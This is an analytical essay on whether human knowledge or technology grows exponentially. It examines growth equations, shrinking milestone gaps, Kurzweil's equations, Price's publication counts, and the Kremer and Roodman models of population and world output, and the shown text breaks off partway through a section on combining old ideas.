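# Does the history of technology show that understanding grows exponentially?

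## What the claim says and what could confirm it

Accelerating change is the idea, common in futures studies and the history of technology, that technical progress has sped up over the long run and is still speeding up. Its most familiar form holds that human knowledge, or human understanding, grows exponentially. This means it grows by a constant percentage per unit of time, like money at fixed compound interest, so its doubling time never changes. Writers usually support the claim by listing milestones, the inventions or events they pick out as major steps, and pointing out that the gaps between them get shorter towards the present.

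Fire and metals are the usual examples of accelerating progress. Our World in Data's *Technology over the long run* (2023) puts 2.4 million years between the first stone tools and the control of fire, but 66 years between the Wright brothers' first flight and the Moon landing. A Penn State course page, *Why Did it Take So Long Between the Bronze Age and the Iron Age?*, is about why iron took about 2,000 years to replace bronze, and Discover Magazine's *From Stone Tools to Guns* describes a similar gap between the first metal swords and the first steel ones. In the usual account, later advances come quickly. The best-known version is Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), in which major shifts once took tens of thousands of years and now take only a few.

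The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, describes a simplified timeline of this kind as showing an "exponential pace of progress". Inferring exponential growth from the shrinking gaps between events leaves out what is growing and how big each step was, though the conclusion may still be true.

### What might be growing

"Knowledge" can refer to at least four quantities here. The first is understanding, which means knowing why something works, well enough to explain it and predict new cases. The second is know-how, the ability to produce a result reliably, whether or not anyone can explain why the method works. The third is the number of inventions, and the fourth is economic output, the value of what people produce.

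Economists who write about the growth of ideas mostly mean know-how. Jones (2004), in *Growth and Ideas*, describes ideas as "instructions or recipes", which any number of people can follow at once without using them up. A cook can follow a recipe without knowing any chemistry. Jones also distinguishes the stock of ideas from output. In the simplest version of the model, output per person is proportional to the stock of ideas raised to a power, σ, so income grows σ times as fast as ideas do. If σ were one half, ideas would have to grow by 4 per cent a year to raise incomes by 2 per cent, and we could not work out the growth rate of ideas from income figures alone.

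Output is the easiest of the four to measure, because it is recorded in dollars. In a later paper, Jones notes that GDP per person in the United States has grown at around 2 per cent a year for 150 years, doubling about every 35 years. That is very close to exponential growth. World output over a longer period has not grown at a steady rate. The economist David Roodman uses a series that starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE and ends at about $74 trillion in 2019, both in 1990 dollars (*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) explains the figures). Output therefore doubled roughly fifteen and a half times in 12,000 years. At a constant growth rate, each doubling would have taken about 775 years, but the latest took 19. The starting figure is a guess, 4 million people times a subsistence income of $400, but an error of a factor of ten would add or remove only about three doublings.

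Exponential growth is a good description of American incomes since the nineteenth century but a bad one of world economic output since farming began, and neither series measures understanding.

### The growth curves

Write K for whichever quantity is in question. One equation covers most of the curves that people have proposed for it:

dK/dt = cK^φ

The left side is the amount K gains per unit of time, and c sets the overall pace. The exponent φ (phi) determines how the existing stock affects the next addition. Jones explains it by two opposite effects. Past discoveries may make today's researchers more productive, which raises φ and is called the "standing on shoulders" effect. But people may also have made the easiest discoveries first, which lowers φ. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the same equation case by case to study how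 quickly AI systems might improve their successors, but the mathematics holds for any K.

Dividing both sides by K gives the percentage growth rate, cK^(φ−1). How this rate changes as K rises depends on whether φ is below, equal to or above 1. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as K rises, so each doubling takes longer than the last, even though K may still gain more each year. If φ equals 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is above 1, the rate rises with K and growth is hyperbolic, meaning that the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date.

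For example, if K starts at 1 and c is 0.01 per year, every curve initially grows at 1 per cent a year.

| φ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 years | 200 years | 400 years |
| 0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years |
| 2 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years |

In the bottom row, the doublings take 50, 25, 12.5, 6.25 years and so on, which add up to 100 years, so the formula has no finite value at year 100. A higher φ brings that date closer. From the same start, a lower φ of 1.5 would put it at year 200.

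Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite, so a hyperbolic model could describe reality only for a while. Lecture notes from the University of Copenhagen rule out the hyperbolic case for this reason. Ord replies, in effect, that exponential growth also runs into limits eventually, and that a formula can fit a long stretch of history very well before it fails. That seems right, and it means that a formula can predict infinity and still describe the past correctly. Ord also points out a narrow band of curves between the two types. If dK/dt equals K times the logarithm of K, growth eventually outruns every exponential but K stays finite at every date, so growth can be faster than exponential without being hyperbolic.

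Limits have a standard curve of their own, the logistic, an S-shape that starts out like an exponential and levels off at a ceiling M:

dK/dt = cK(1 − K/M)

If the ceiling is 1,000 and c stays at 0.01, then when K reaches 100, after more than six doublings, it is still growing at 0.9 per cent a year, compared with the 1 per cent that exponential growth would give. The rate falls to 0.5 per cent at 500 and 0.1 per cent at 900. Few historical series are good enough to distinguish 0.9 per cent from 1 per cent, so people living on the early part of a logistic curve would have good reason to call it exponential.

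A steady exponential is also weaker evidence about φ than it looks, because c includes the effect of the number of researchers. Jones puts that number into the equation explicitly. If the research workforce grows at a rate n and φ is below 1, the stock of ideas eventually grows exponentially at the rate n/(1 − φ). With n at 1 per cent and φ at one half, ideas grow by 2 per cent a year for as long as the workforce keeps growing at that rate. If the number of researchers were fixed, the percentage growth in ideas would decline over time.

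φ can also change over time. *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation*, a 2014 paper on invention networks, plots the rate of growth of US patents against their number. The plot is consistent with exponential growth during the industrial revolution, slower growth over a period that includes the Great Depression and both world wars, and growth with φ close to 2 after 1980. Patents are a crude measure because each counts as one, whatever its value. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) describes how researchers have also fitted equations of this kind to productivity across the economy and to single technologies such as computer hardware. We can't infer the exponent for farming from one found for computer chips, let alone the exponent for understanding.

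### What shrinking gaps can show

Arguments from a list of dates go back at least to François Meyer, who in 1947 found a law of acceleration in four upswings of human development. Roodman's paper *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020) gives Meyer's dates as 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The gaps shrink from about 3,950 years to 1,650 and then 650, but which of the curves do they fit?

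The dates of milestones alone cannot settle whether understanding grows exponentially, as an invented example shows. Suppose six milestones fall in the years below and K starts at 1. The last three columns give K under three assumptions about the size of each step.

| Year | Gap since last milestone | K if each step adds 1 | K if each step doubles K | K if shorter gaps mean smaller steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
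| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1000 | 1000 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1585 | 585 | 3 | 4 | 2.6 |
| 2000 | 415 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| 2322 | 322 | 5 | 16 | 3.3 |
| 2585 | 263 | 6 | 32 | 3.6 |

If every milestone adds the same amount, K is 2 in the year 1000, 4 in 2000 and 8 in 3000. This is exponential growth with a doubling time of a thousand years. The gaps between milestones shrink because each milestone adds a smaller percentage to K than the last, and K takes less time to grow by a smaller percentage when its growth rate is constant.

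If every milestone doubles K, exponential growth would space the milestones equally, one per doubling time. But the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second 585, the third 415, and the last 263. Under this assumption, the same dates imply that growth is faster than exponential.

If the later milestones are smaller in proportion to the gaps before them, K rises by one unit every thousand years throughout. Its growth does not accelerate, and its percentage growth rate falls. A chronicler who lists smaller and smaller events closer to the present would produce such a record unintentionally.

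A list of dates therefore identifies a curve only after someone has assigned a size to each step. Reading shrinking gaps as exponential growth requires assuming that every step added about the same absolute amount to K, so the control of fire must have added about as much as the telegraph did. Many people who tell the story would resist that, since they tend to describe each great invention as multiplying human powers. Their description is much closer to the doubling column, where shrinking gaps are evidence against a constant growth rate.

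How the gaps shrink is also informative. With equal steps, exponential growth makes the gaps shrink slowly, roughly as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and their sum grows without limit. Gaps that halve each time, such as 1,000 years, then 500, then 250, never add up to more than 2,000 years, so infinitely many milestones would have to occur within that time. Ord proves that when K grows in steps, it passes every level by a finite date exactly when the gaps have a finite sum and the additions to K, which need not get larger, have an infinite one.

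Meyer's gaps appear to fall in this steeper class, though there are only three to judge from. Each is about two fifths of the one before. If they kept shrinking in that proportion, they would shrink to nothing shortly before the year 2200, and no exponential with equal steps fits them. The timeline at The Roots of Progress looks steeper still, because each gap is far longer than all the time since it ended. "Exponential" was probably too weak a word there, and the phrase "super-exponential trend" appears in a later exchange on the same author's newsletter.

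Measuring the steps independently could help test the claim. Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, tries to estimate, in arbitrary units, how much complexity 14 milestones since the domestication of fire have added to human affairs. The fitted curve is a bell that peaks around now, with the next comparable milestone due around 2050. So another list of dates, with a different rule for measuring the steps, supports a coming decline.

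Even when people agree on how to measure something, whether its growth is exponential can depend on the scale. Ord gives the example of chess, where Elo ratings, the usual measure of playing strength, are logarithms of a more basic quantity that gives the odds of one player beating another. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, so their odds against a fixed opponent have grown roughly exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. Understanding has no agreed unit, so "understanding grows exponentially" has no definite meaning until the person claiming it picks a scale and justifies that choice.

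Confirming the claim would require naming a quantity and choosing a scale before looking at the dates, then finding several doublings in a row that each take about the same time. The long series for world output doesn't show this pattern, but American income per person does, over about four doublings.

### Five readings of the record

Those who call the growth exponential think it has kept one constant percentage rate throughout the record, and that early growth was too small to see because it started from almost nothing. Others, Roodman among them, think the growth rate itself has risen with the size of the human enterprise, so that doubling times have tended to fall since prehistory. The economist Robin Hanson instead divides history into growth modes, long periods such as foraging, farming and industry that each have a roughly steady rate, with a surge from each to the next. More pessimistic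 observers think that research productivity, the progress obtained per unit of research effort, falls as the easy discoveries run out, and that only ever more researchers have kept progress going. Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI*, suggests that part of the acceleration may come from how people remember. Societies may give equal space in memory to ever longer stretches of the past, which would make important events seem to speed up towards the present whatever century people lived in.

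## The case for exponential growth

The comparison of knowledge to compound interest goes back at least to the sociologist William Ogburn, who argued in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1923) that the existing stock of inventions helps determine how quickly new ones appear. If additions are proportional to the stock, φ equals 1. Kurzweil later turned this idea into a general law, and historians of science looked for the same pattern by counting papers.

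### Tools that make better tools

Kurzweil's argument starts from feedback. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (2004), he points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while later engineers used computers to work out many details of the next generation. He thinks biological evolution sped up for a similar reason, since DNA recorded earlier successes that further experiments could build on. He adds that innovators try to improve things by multiples. An engineer wants a chip twice as fast as the last one, however fast that was.

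Exponential growth can end when resources run out, as it did when rabbits in Australia ran out of food and space. Kurzweil argues that technology has two resources that are close to unlimited, its own increasingly powerful tools and the new options that come from human ingenuity and changing markets. He accepts that any single method follows an S-curve and levels off. But as a method matures, people invest in alternatives, and a successor has usually found a niche already. In the 1950s, for example, engineers kept shrinking vacuum tubes until they could no longer maintain the vacuum. By about 1960, transistors had a strong market in portable radios. Kurzweil counts five such methods in computing since the US census of 1890, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and computing power per dollar kept rising through all of them.

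In *Big and Small* (2009), the astronomer Ron Ekers describes a similar example from particle physics, the Livingston curve, which plots the energy of accelerators over time. Each type of accelerator improved exponentially until it reached a ceiling, and then physicists introduced another type. Over 60 years the energies rose by a factor of ten billion, doubling every 1.8 years on average.

A series of S-curves adds up to an exponential only under particular conditions. If a new method arrives every 20 years and each has a ceiling ten times higher than the last, overall growth is exponential. If each ceiling is higher by a fixed amount instead, growth is linear, and if new methods take longer and longer to arrive, growth slows down. Kurzweil gives a reason to expect a successor in most cases, but not to expect successors to arrive at regular intervals and raise the ceiling by the same multiple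 each time.

Ekers writes that when a field reaches a ceiling, its progress can become chaotic, the field can die out, or a change of technology can start a new period of growth. He concludes that the fields still active today must all be growing exponentially because the others have died, though he calls this conclusion rather simplified. If it is even partly right, graphs of thriving technologies have a selection bias that makes exponential growth look more universal than it is.

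### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil also put the argument into equations, using computing as the example. V is computing power, measured in calculations per second per unit of cost. W is what he calls "world knowledge", but he defines it as knowledge of how to design and build computing devices. It is know-how about one technology. The model makes two assumptions:

V = C₁W

dW/dt = C₂V

The first is that computing power is proportional to knowledge of how to build computers. The second is that this knowledge accumulates in proportion to computing power, because engineers use computers to design computers. Putting the first into the second gives

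dW/dt = C₁C₂W, and so W = W₀e^(C₁C₂t)

where W₀ is the starting value. W grows at the constant rate C₁C₂, and V grows with it.

The result depends on both relationships being proportional. Kurzweil describes the first as conservative, since independent innovations multiply each other's effects. If V rose with the square of W, φ would be 2 and growth would be hyperbolic. If V rose with the square root, φ would be one half and growth would be slower than exponential. We can't determine from the equations which of these is true of computers, so the case has to depend on data.

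The data that Kurzweil collected did not fit a plain exponential. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. He therefore added spending on computation, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate, a:

N = N₀e^(at)

dW/dt = C₂NV = C₁C₂NW

The percentage growth rate of W is now C₁C₂N, so it rises in step with spending. Kurzweil calls the outcome a double exponential, meaning an exponential whose growth rate also grows exponentially. But the solution printed in the 2001 essay has a different form. It raises a constant to a multiple of t, and then raises the result to another multiple of t. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the exponent is proportional to t². The correct solution is

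W = W₀ exp[(C₁C₂N₀/a)(e^(at) − 1)]

An exponential in t² and a true double exponential accelerate differently. Suppose W is growing at 10 per cent a year at one date and 20 per cent a year twenty years later. With an exponent in t², the growth rate rises by the same amount every twenty years, so it next reaches 30 and then 40 per cent. In a true double exponential it rises by the same proportion, to 40 and then 80 per cent. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, repeats the t² version and also calls it a double exponential. Kurzweil got the solution right in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*.

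The corrected model conflicts with Kurzweil's own figures. The double exponential he fitted to twentieth-century computers implies a doubling time of about 4.1 years in 1900 and 1.2 years in 2000, so the growth rate rose 3.4 times. Since the model makes the growth rate proportional to spending, spending on computation should have risen 3.4 times too. According to the appendix, that spending was about a trillion dollars a year by 2005. The world would then have been spending nearly $300 billion a year in 1900, when the relevant machines were mechanical calculators and census tabulators. Actual spending must have grown far more than 3.4 times, so it raised the growth rate much less than the model implies.

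Sandberg objects instead that N grows at a fixed rate whatever happens to W. If better computers made the economy richer, and a richer economy spent more on computers, the feedback would push φ above 1 and growth would be hyperbolic. Kurzweil rejects hyperbolic growth because he finds infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy. In the appendix he proposes dW/dt = W + W ln W, which falls in the narrow band that Ord identified between exponential and hyperbolic growth. He justifies the logarithm by analogy with the internet, where he assumes the value to each user rises with the logarithm of the number of users. It isn't clear why the growth of knowledge should follow the same rule as the value of a network.

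Sandberg also reviews a purely theoretical argument for setting φ at exactly 1. The usual objection to infinite knowledge rules out a φ above 1. The argument adds a second condition, that knowledge should shrink towards nothing as we run the equation backwards but never reach zero at a finite date. This rules out a φ below 1, leaving only exponential growth. Sandberg's answer is much the same as Ord's, and the second condition is weak anyway because human knowledge did have a beginning.

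### A doubling every decade

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that the overall rate of technical progress is doubling about every decade. He concludes that a century of progress at the 2001 rate will take 25 years. Critics dispute the lists of milestones behind the claim, but we can check separately whether the 25-year figure follows from the doubling rate.

If the rate doubles smoothly every ten years, the progress made in the next T years, measured in years at today's rate, is (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1). For T = 25 this gives about 67 years' worth, and a century's worth would take almost 30 years. Kurzweil's figure of 100 years' worth in 25 years would result from applying to each decade the rate reached only at its end. Ten years at double today's rate, ten at four times and five at eight times give 20 + 40 + 40 = 100. The same shortcut gives roughly his figure of 20,000 years' worth of progress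 for the twenty-first century, while the smooth calculation gives about 14,800. These errors are modest, and a rate that doubled somewhat faster than once a decade would make up for them.

Extending the claim backwards raises a bigger problem. If the rate of progress had always doubled every ten years, the whole twentieth century would amount to about 14 years of progress at the year-2000 rate. (Kurzweil put the figure at 25 years in 2001 and 20 in 2004.) Everything before 1900, including fire, farming, writing, steel, calculus and the steam engine, would amount to 0.014 years, or about five days.

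Kurzweil's own dates also rule out a doubling every decade over the past thousand years. He writes that a major shift took a century or two around the year 1000 and takes a few years now. If "a few" means three, the pace has doubled five or six times since then, while a doubling every decade would have meant a hundred doublings. His dates give an average doubling time of 165 to 200 years. He also says that the rate of acceleration is itself growing, which means that the doubling time has shortened. His law therefore describes growth faster than exponential, and the ten-year doubling could apply only to recent decades.

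Kurzweil's argument about the brain concerns understanding more directly than evidence from chips or major shifts in technology does. According to AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, he argues that the resolution of brain scanning and the size of brain databases both double about once a year, and that the ability to model the brain follows closely behind. Scanning resolution and database size measure tools and data, so the conclusion that understanding grows exponentially depends on the further assumption that it keeps pace with them.

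### Counting papers and discoveries

Counts of scientific work go back further than records of computer performance. According to Ekers, the physicist and historian Derek de Solla Price began counting after he noticed that his stacks of the Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* grew exponentially. He was teaching in Singapore in 1948 and had a set covering 1665 to 1850 at home while his college built its library.

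In *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951), Price plotted two running totals. The first was the number of entries in *Physics Abstracts*, a journal of summaries, since 1900. Between 1920 and 1937 this total followed an exponential curve very closely, doubling every ten or eleven years, but that period covers fewer than two doublings. The second was the number of papers on determinants and matrices, a branch of mathematics. From an effective start of one paper in 1760, it doubled every 11.8 years until 1880. Those ten doublings are good evidence of exponential growth in one specialised field.

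After 1880, the number of papers on determinants grew linearly. Price suggests that leading research had moved to other subjects. Each discovery in a new field attracts more people, while a familiar subject keeps a steady number of researchers. Science as a whole could then keep growing exponentially as new fields replace old ones, much as Kurzweil's S-curves replace each other.

In *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science* (1965), Price applies the claim to all of science. He reports that its literature and workforce had doubled every 10 to 15 years since Newton's time, growing almost a millionfold in nearly 300 years. He explains this growth through citations. The average paper is cited about once a year, and a new paper needs to cite about 12 earlier ones, so every 12 existing papers lead to one new paper a year, or growth of about 8 per cent.

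The explanation is close to circular, because every citation one paper receives is a reference in another. If the literature grew by 4 per cent a year and each paper still had 12 references, the average paper would receive about half a citation a year. Price's numbers would be consistent with each other at any growth rate, so the explanation can't show why the rate is 8 per cent or why it should stay constant.

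Other counts give different growth rates. In *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Mesoudi (2011) fits a curve to Kenneth May's data on published mathematics abstracts and gets growth of 2.5 per cent a year from 1868 to 1965. *A Century of Science* (2017) reports that the yearly number of publications in all subjects doubled every 12 years between 1900 and 2015, with interruptions around the two world wars. *Growth rates of modern science* (Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz, 2020) combines four large databases to estimate growth since modern science began.

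| What the count covers | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers on determinants and matrices | 1760–1880 | 6.1% | 11.8 years | Price |
| Physics abstracts | 1920–1937 | 6.5–7.2% | 10–11 years | Price |
| Mathematics abstracts | 1868–1965 | 2.5% | 28 years | Mesoudi, from May's data |
| Publications in all subjects | 1900–2015 | 5.9% | 12 years | *A Century of Science* |
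| Publications in four databases | Early modern science to the late 2010s | 4.1% | 17.3 years | Bornmann and colleagues |

In 1951 Price wondered whether a doubling time of about eleven years might be a universal constant. The table makes that very unlikely, because mathematics took more than twice as long to double as physics did. However, the table covers different periods for the two fields.

The rate has also changed over time. Bornmann and colleagues found that five periods with different growth rates fit the record better than a single exponential, and they connect the changes to events such as industrialisation and the Second World War. *Growth rates of modern science* (2014), an earlier study by two of the same researchers, counted the older works cited in recent papers. It found growth of less than 1 per cent a year until the mid-eighteenth century, 2 to 3 per cent until the period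 between the world wars, and 8 to 9 per cent after that. This method probably exaggerates the acceleration. Scientists prefer to cite recent work, and Price estimated that a paper's citation rate halves in ten years, so the count misses more of the older literature. The four databases avoid this problem, but their coverage of early work is also uneven.

These totals give a trivial paper the same weight as a great one. The psychologist Harvey Lehman tried to avoid this in 1947 by counting only contributions that historians regarded as outstanding, in eleven fields including chemistry, genetics and geology. *Complexity and technological evolution* describes the result as exponential growth beginning around the scientific revolution. Lehman's count is evidence that the pattern isn't just due to minor papers, though it relies on historians to judge every period by the same standard. Price thought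 that better work grew more slowly. *The Rate of Growth of Mathematics During Four Centuries* (1968) gives his estimate that low-grade work doubled in about ten years and work of very high quality in about twenty. Both rates are exponential, but over a century low-grade work would grow about a thousandfold and very high-quality work about 32-fold. Even the best papers may not be a measure of understanding.

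### Why the counts might grow exponentially

Enquist, Ghirlanda and colleagues (2008), in *Why does human culture increase exponentially?*, looked for the conditions that would produce exponential growth in poems and musical works as well as discoveries. In their models, people who only copy can at best preserve the culture they have, and if each person adds a fixed number of new things, the total grows in a straight line. Culture grows exponentially only if existing culture makes people more creative, so that a composer who knows more music produces, on average, more new music. This is the feedback Ogburn compared to compound interest, here acting through individual creativity.

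Growth in the number of creators could produce the same curve without any such feedback. In *A Century of Science*, the number of publishing authors doubled every 11 years, while the number of publications doubled every 12. If we treat each paper as one idea and use Jones's version of the growth equation, which includes the number of researchers, φ is slightly below zero. On these figures, existing papers did not help people write more papers, and all the growth came from having more authors. Similarly, Price suggested in 1951 that the amount published in a year was directly proportional to the number of people doing research.

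The publication counts are good evidence that scientific activity has grown roughly exponentially for long periods, but poor evidence for the mechanism that both Kurzweil and Enquist et al. propose. If growth depends on recruiting more scientists, it can't outpace population growth forever.

### Price's ceiling

Price himself, who is often cited for the exponential law, thought that "all the apparently exponential laws of growth must ultimately be logistic" (quoted in Mesoudi). In their foreword to his *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*, Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield also stress that he attached more importance to the logistic shape than to the exponential growth. He calculated that if science grew by another factor of a hundred, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog in the population" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek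 J. de Solla Price*).

He thought the slowdown had already begun. In 1965 he wrote that growth in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries had been falling behind the old trend since about 1950. He expected the change from free to saturated growth to take about three doubling times, or 30 to 45 years, however high the ceiling was. On a logistic curve, rising from a quarter of the ceiling to three quarters takes roughly that long. But he expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

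How well the exponential trend held up depends on what one counts. The Wilson Quarterly extended Price's line for scientific journals to the year 2000 and got a million journals, about 25 times the actual number of about 40,000. The trend in the number of papers held up much better. In Bornmann and colleagues' data, which run to the late 2010s, world output was still growing. The two results are compatible because each journal can publish more papers.

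Price also doubted that the raw count was the right scale. He suggested that an author's step from the first paper to the second is about as big as the step from the tenth to the twentieth or from the hundredth to the two-hundredth. He proposed measuring a field's stature by the logarithm of its number of authors or journals. On that scale, exponential growth becomes linear, so science that doubles in size every 15 years gains the same amount of stature in each 15-year period.

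## The case for growth faster than exponential

The economist Paul Romer, quoted by Jason Crawford in the newsletter Roots of Progress, argues that the growth rate can't have been constant. Suppose income per person was $40,000 in 2000 and had grown at the modern rate of 2 per cent a year for the previous thousand years. In the year 1000 it would have been a hundredth of a cent, far too little to live on. So the growth rate must have risen at some point. One explanation is a feedback between people and technology. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and the extra output feeds more people.

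### From people to ideas and back

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this feedback into a model. Output Y depends on the level of technology A, the population p and a fixed amount of land:

Y = Ap^α

The exponent α is less than 1 because each extra farmer on the same land adds less output than the one before. Income per person is Ap^(α−1), so it rises as technology (A) improves and falls as population (p) grows.

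Kremer then follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that population grows when income is above some subsistence level and shrinks when it is below. An invention makes people richer only until their numbers catch up. If income always returns to the same level, population must be proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), so it grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. With α at two thirds, a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people. Ashraf and Galor (2011) found that before 1500, better technology went with denser populations but had no significant effect on income per person, which supports this step.

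The last assumption is that each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many other people there are. Since everyone can use the same idea at once, twice as many people means twice as many ideas for everyone. Technology then grows at the rate gp, where g is research productivity per person. Putting the steps together gives

(1/p)(dp/dt) = gp/(1−α)

The growth rate of population p is proportional to p, so the increase in p per unit of time is proportional to p². This is the growth equation with φ equal to 2, so growth is hyperbolic. If c is g/(1−α) and p₀ is the starting population, then p = p₀/(1 − cp₀t), which becomes infinite when t reaches 1/(cp₀).

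Technology and the workforce can grow faster than exponentially together even if neither does so alone. *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth* (2011) describes a case in which technology grows more slowly than exponentially if the workforce is fixed, and the workforce grows exponentially if technology is fixed. When each affects the other, both reach infinity at a finite date. Growth can also keep accelerating if each invention adds a smaller proportion to existing technology. Kremer shows that if every invention adds the same absolute amount to technology, A, the growth rate of population, p, still rises roughly as p^(2/3).

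### Testing the feedback on population

The model predicts that population should have grown faster when there were more people. Kremer's averages, with doubling times worked out from them, fit that prediction:

| Period | Population growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000–10,000 BCE | below 0.00073% | over 95,000 years |
| 10,000 BCE–1 CE | 0.037% | about 1,900 years |
| 1–1600 CE | 0.073% | about 950 years |
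| 1960–1970 | 2.0% | 34 years |

Kremer found that, across 37 periods since one million BCE, the population growth rate was about 0.52 percentage points higher for each additional billion people. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, the figure should have been zero. The early population figures are rough guesses, but random errors in them would tend to hide the pattern. An estimate that is too low makes the growth after it look too fast, so small populations appear to grow quickly. The relationship also held in three other sets of population estimates.

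But anything else that sped up human progress over the same period could have produced the same correlation. Kremer's other test compares regions that lost contact with each other around 10,000 BCE, when melting ice caps raised the sea over the land bridges. The larger regions could support more people, so they should have developed faster.

| Region | Land area (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Technology around 1500 |
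|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | The most advanced |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | No boomerangs, spear-throwers or polished stone tools |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | Inhabitants had died out |

If technology were unrelated to population, the chance of the four inhabited regions falling in this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. These odds are evidence against coincidence, but they don't show that population was the cause. For example, a large landmass also has more plants and animals to domesticate and a wider range of climates.

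The model predicts the size of the differences less accurately. When Kremer chose g/(1−α) to match the Old World's density, the model gave 0.034 people per square kilometre for Australia, which is fairly close, but only 0.056 for the Americas, about a sixth of the estimated density. Still, the comparison is better evidence for the feedback than the world totals are, because the regions started with similar technology and then developed separately.

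### World output since 10,000 BCE

Roodman looked for the same pattern in gross world product, the total output of the world economy. The core of the model is

growth rate of y = s·y^B

where y is output, s sets the overall pace and B determines how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy. In terms of the earlier equation, φ is 1 + B. A B of 0 would mean exponential growth, and Kremer's simple model has a B of 1 for population. Roodman's preferred estimate for output since 10,000 BCE is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

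Any B above 0 puts φ above 1, so growth is hyperbolic and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Each doubling takes 1/2^B times as long as the one before, or about 68 per cent as long when B is 0.55. If one doubling takes 100 years, it and all later doublings take about 315 years in total.

Roodman also added random shocks whose effects carry forward, so that an epidemic might delay an invention by a thousand years. In simulations starting from 10,000 BCE, output sometimes reached infinity by 3000 BCE and sometimes had not done so by 5000 CE. Actual output stayed mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When the simulations start from output in 2019, the median date for infinity is 2047, with a 95 per cent range of 16 years either way.

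Errors in the ancient data make little difference to that date. When Roodman multiplied or divided the earliest figures by 2.7, and later ones by less, the median moved only to 2043 or 2050. The equation describes the last 12,000 years well but fits the million years before them poorly. With the data extended back to one million BCE, the fitted model gives a 98 per cent chance that an economy starting from that point would never take off.

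Recent growth has also been slower than the model implies. Ignoring the shocks, the time left before output becomes infinite is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate. For that to happen in 2047, output should have been growing at about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. But growth averaged only 3.7 per cent a year over the latest doubling of output, which ended in 2019.

For earlier dates, the model instead predicted too little output. Roodman fitted it to data up to 1700 and simulated the next 120 years. Actual output in 1820, $741 billion, was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations (a p-value of about 0.1, counting both unusually high and unusually low results). That is weak evidence against the model. But output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, even after Roodman refitted the model with each earlier date included. If the model were right,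 the chance of any three given dates in a row all being that high would be about one in a thousand. Hanson and the researcher Ben Garfinkel take misfits like this as a sign that growth came in separate surges.

The infinity comes from treating technology as an input that people can invest in, like any other. Roodman gives the example of an economy with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, producing one unit of output. Suppose investment doubles all four. Doubling the first three doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. With four times as much to invest, each input then rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36. The next round would multiply it by 49. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that labour and technology grow at fixed rates whatever happens to output, which produces steady growth without explaining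 it.

### A gradual acceleration

Crawford, at Roots of Progress, argues that the Industrial Revolution was a faster phase of a process that began before our species existed. English farming had been improving for at least a century before the Industrial Revolution, London had been growing since the mid-1500s, and printing with movable type dates from the 1400s. Stone tools improved too, from about 10 millimetres of cutting edge per gram of stone with the oldest techniques to 25 with some of the most advanced. That is about one and a third doublings over roughly three million years, so early progress was extremely slow by this measure.

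Crawford attributes the slow start to several feedback loops that strengthen each other. Richer economies can spend more on research, better instruments help scientists make discoveries, and larger markets make it worthwhile to build factories and railways. Early societies had little wealth, few good instruments, and small markets. The threshing machine, which separates grain from harvested wheat, shows how these shortages could hold back a single invention. English royal documents mention the idea in 1636, but early machines bruised the grain or broke. Builders needed precise metal parts, which were expensive and hard to make before machine tools, and they could not easily raise money for a factory or deliver heavy machines. Farmers adopted threshing machines widely only in the mid-1800s, once machine shops and railways existed.

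The example helps explain why the growth rate would rise as an economy develops, but it doesn't show that the rise was gradual. If many inventions depended on the same missing parts, they could all have become practical within a few decades, and growth would have come in a surge.

### Combining old ideas

Another possible source of acceleration doesn't depend on population. The economist Brian Arthur proposed that inventions come mainly from combining earlier inventions. The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of inventions. For example, doubling the number of inventions from 100 to 200 raises the number of possible pairs from 4,950 to 19,900.

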